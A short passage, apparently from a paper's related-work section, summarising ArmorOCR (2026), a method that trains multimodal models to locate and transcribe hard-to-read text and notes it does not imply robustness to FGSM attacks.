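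More recent work on robust OCR concentrates on a different threat, text that people can recover from visual context but models overlook or misread. *ArmorOCR* (2026) trains multimodal models to find and read such text. The models learn first from images transformed to make the text easier to read, and then from rewards for locating and transcribing it correctly. After training, they read it better and remain competitive on ordinary OCR tests, but this doesn't imply that they resist FGSM.
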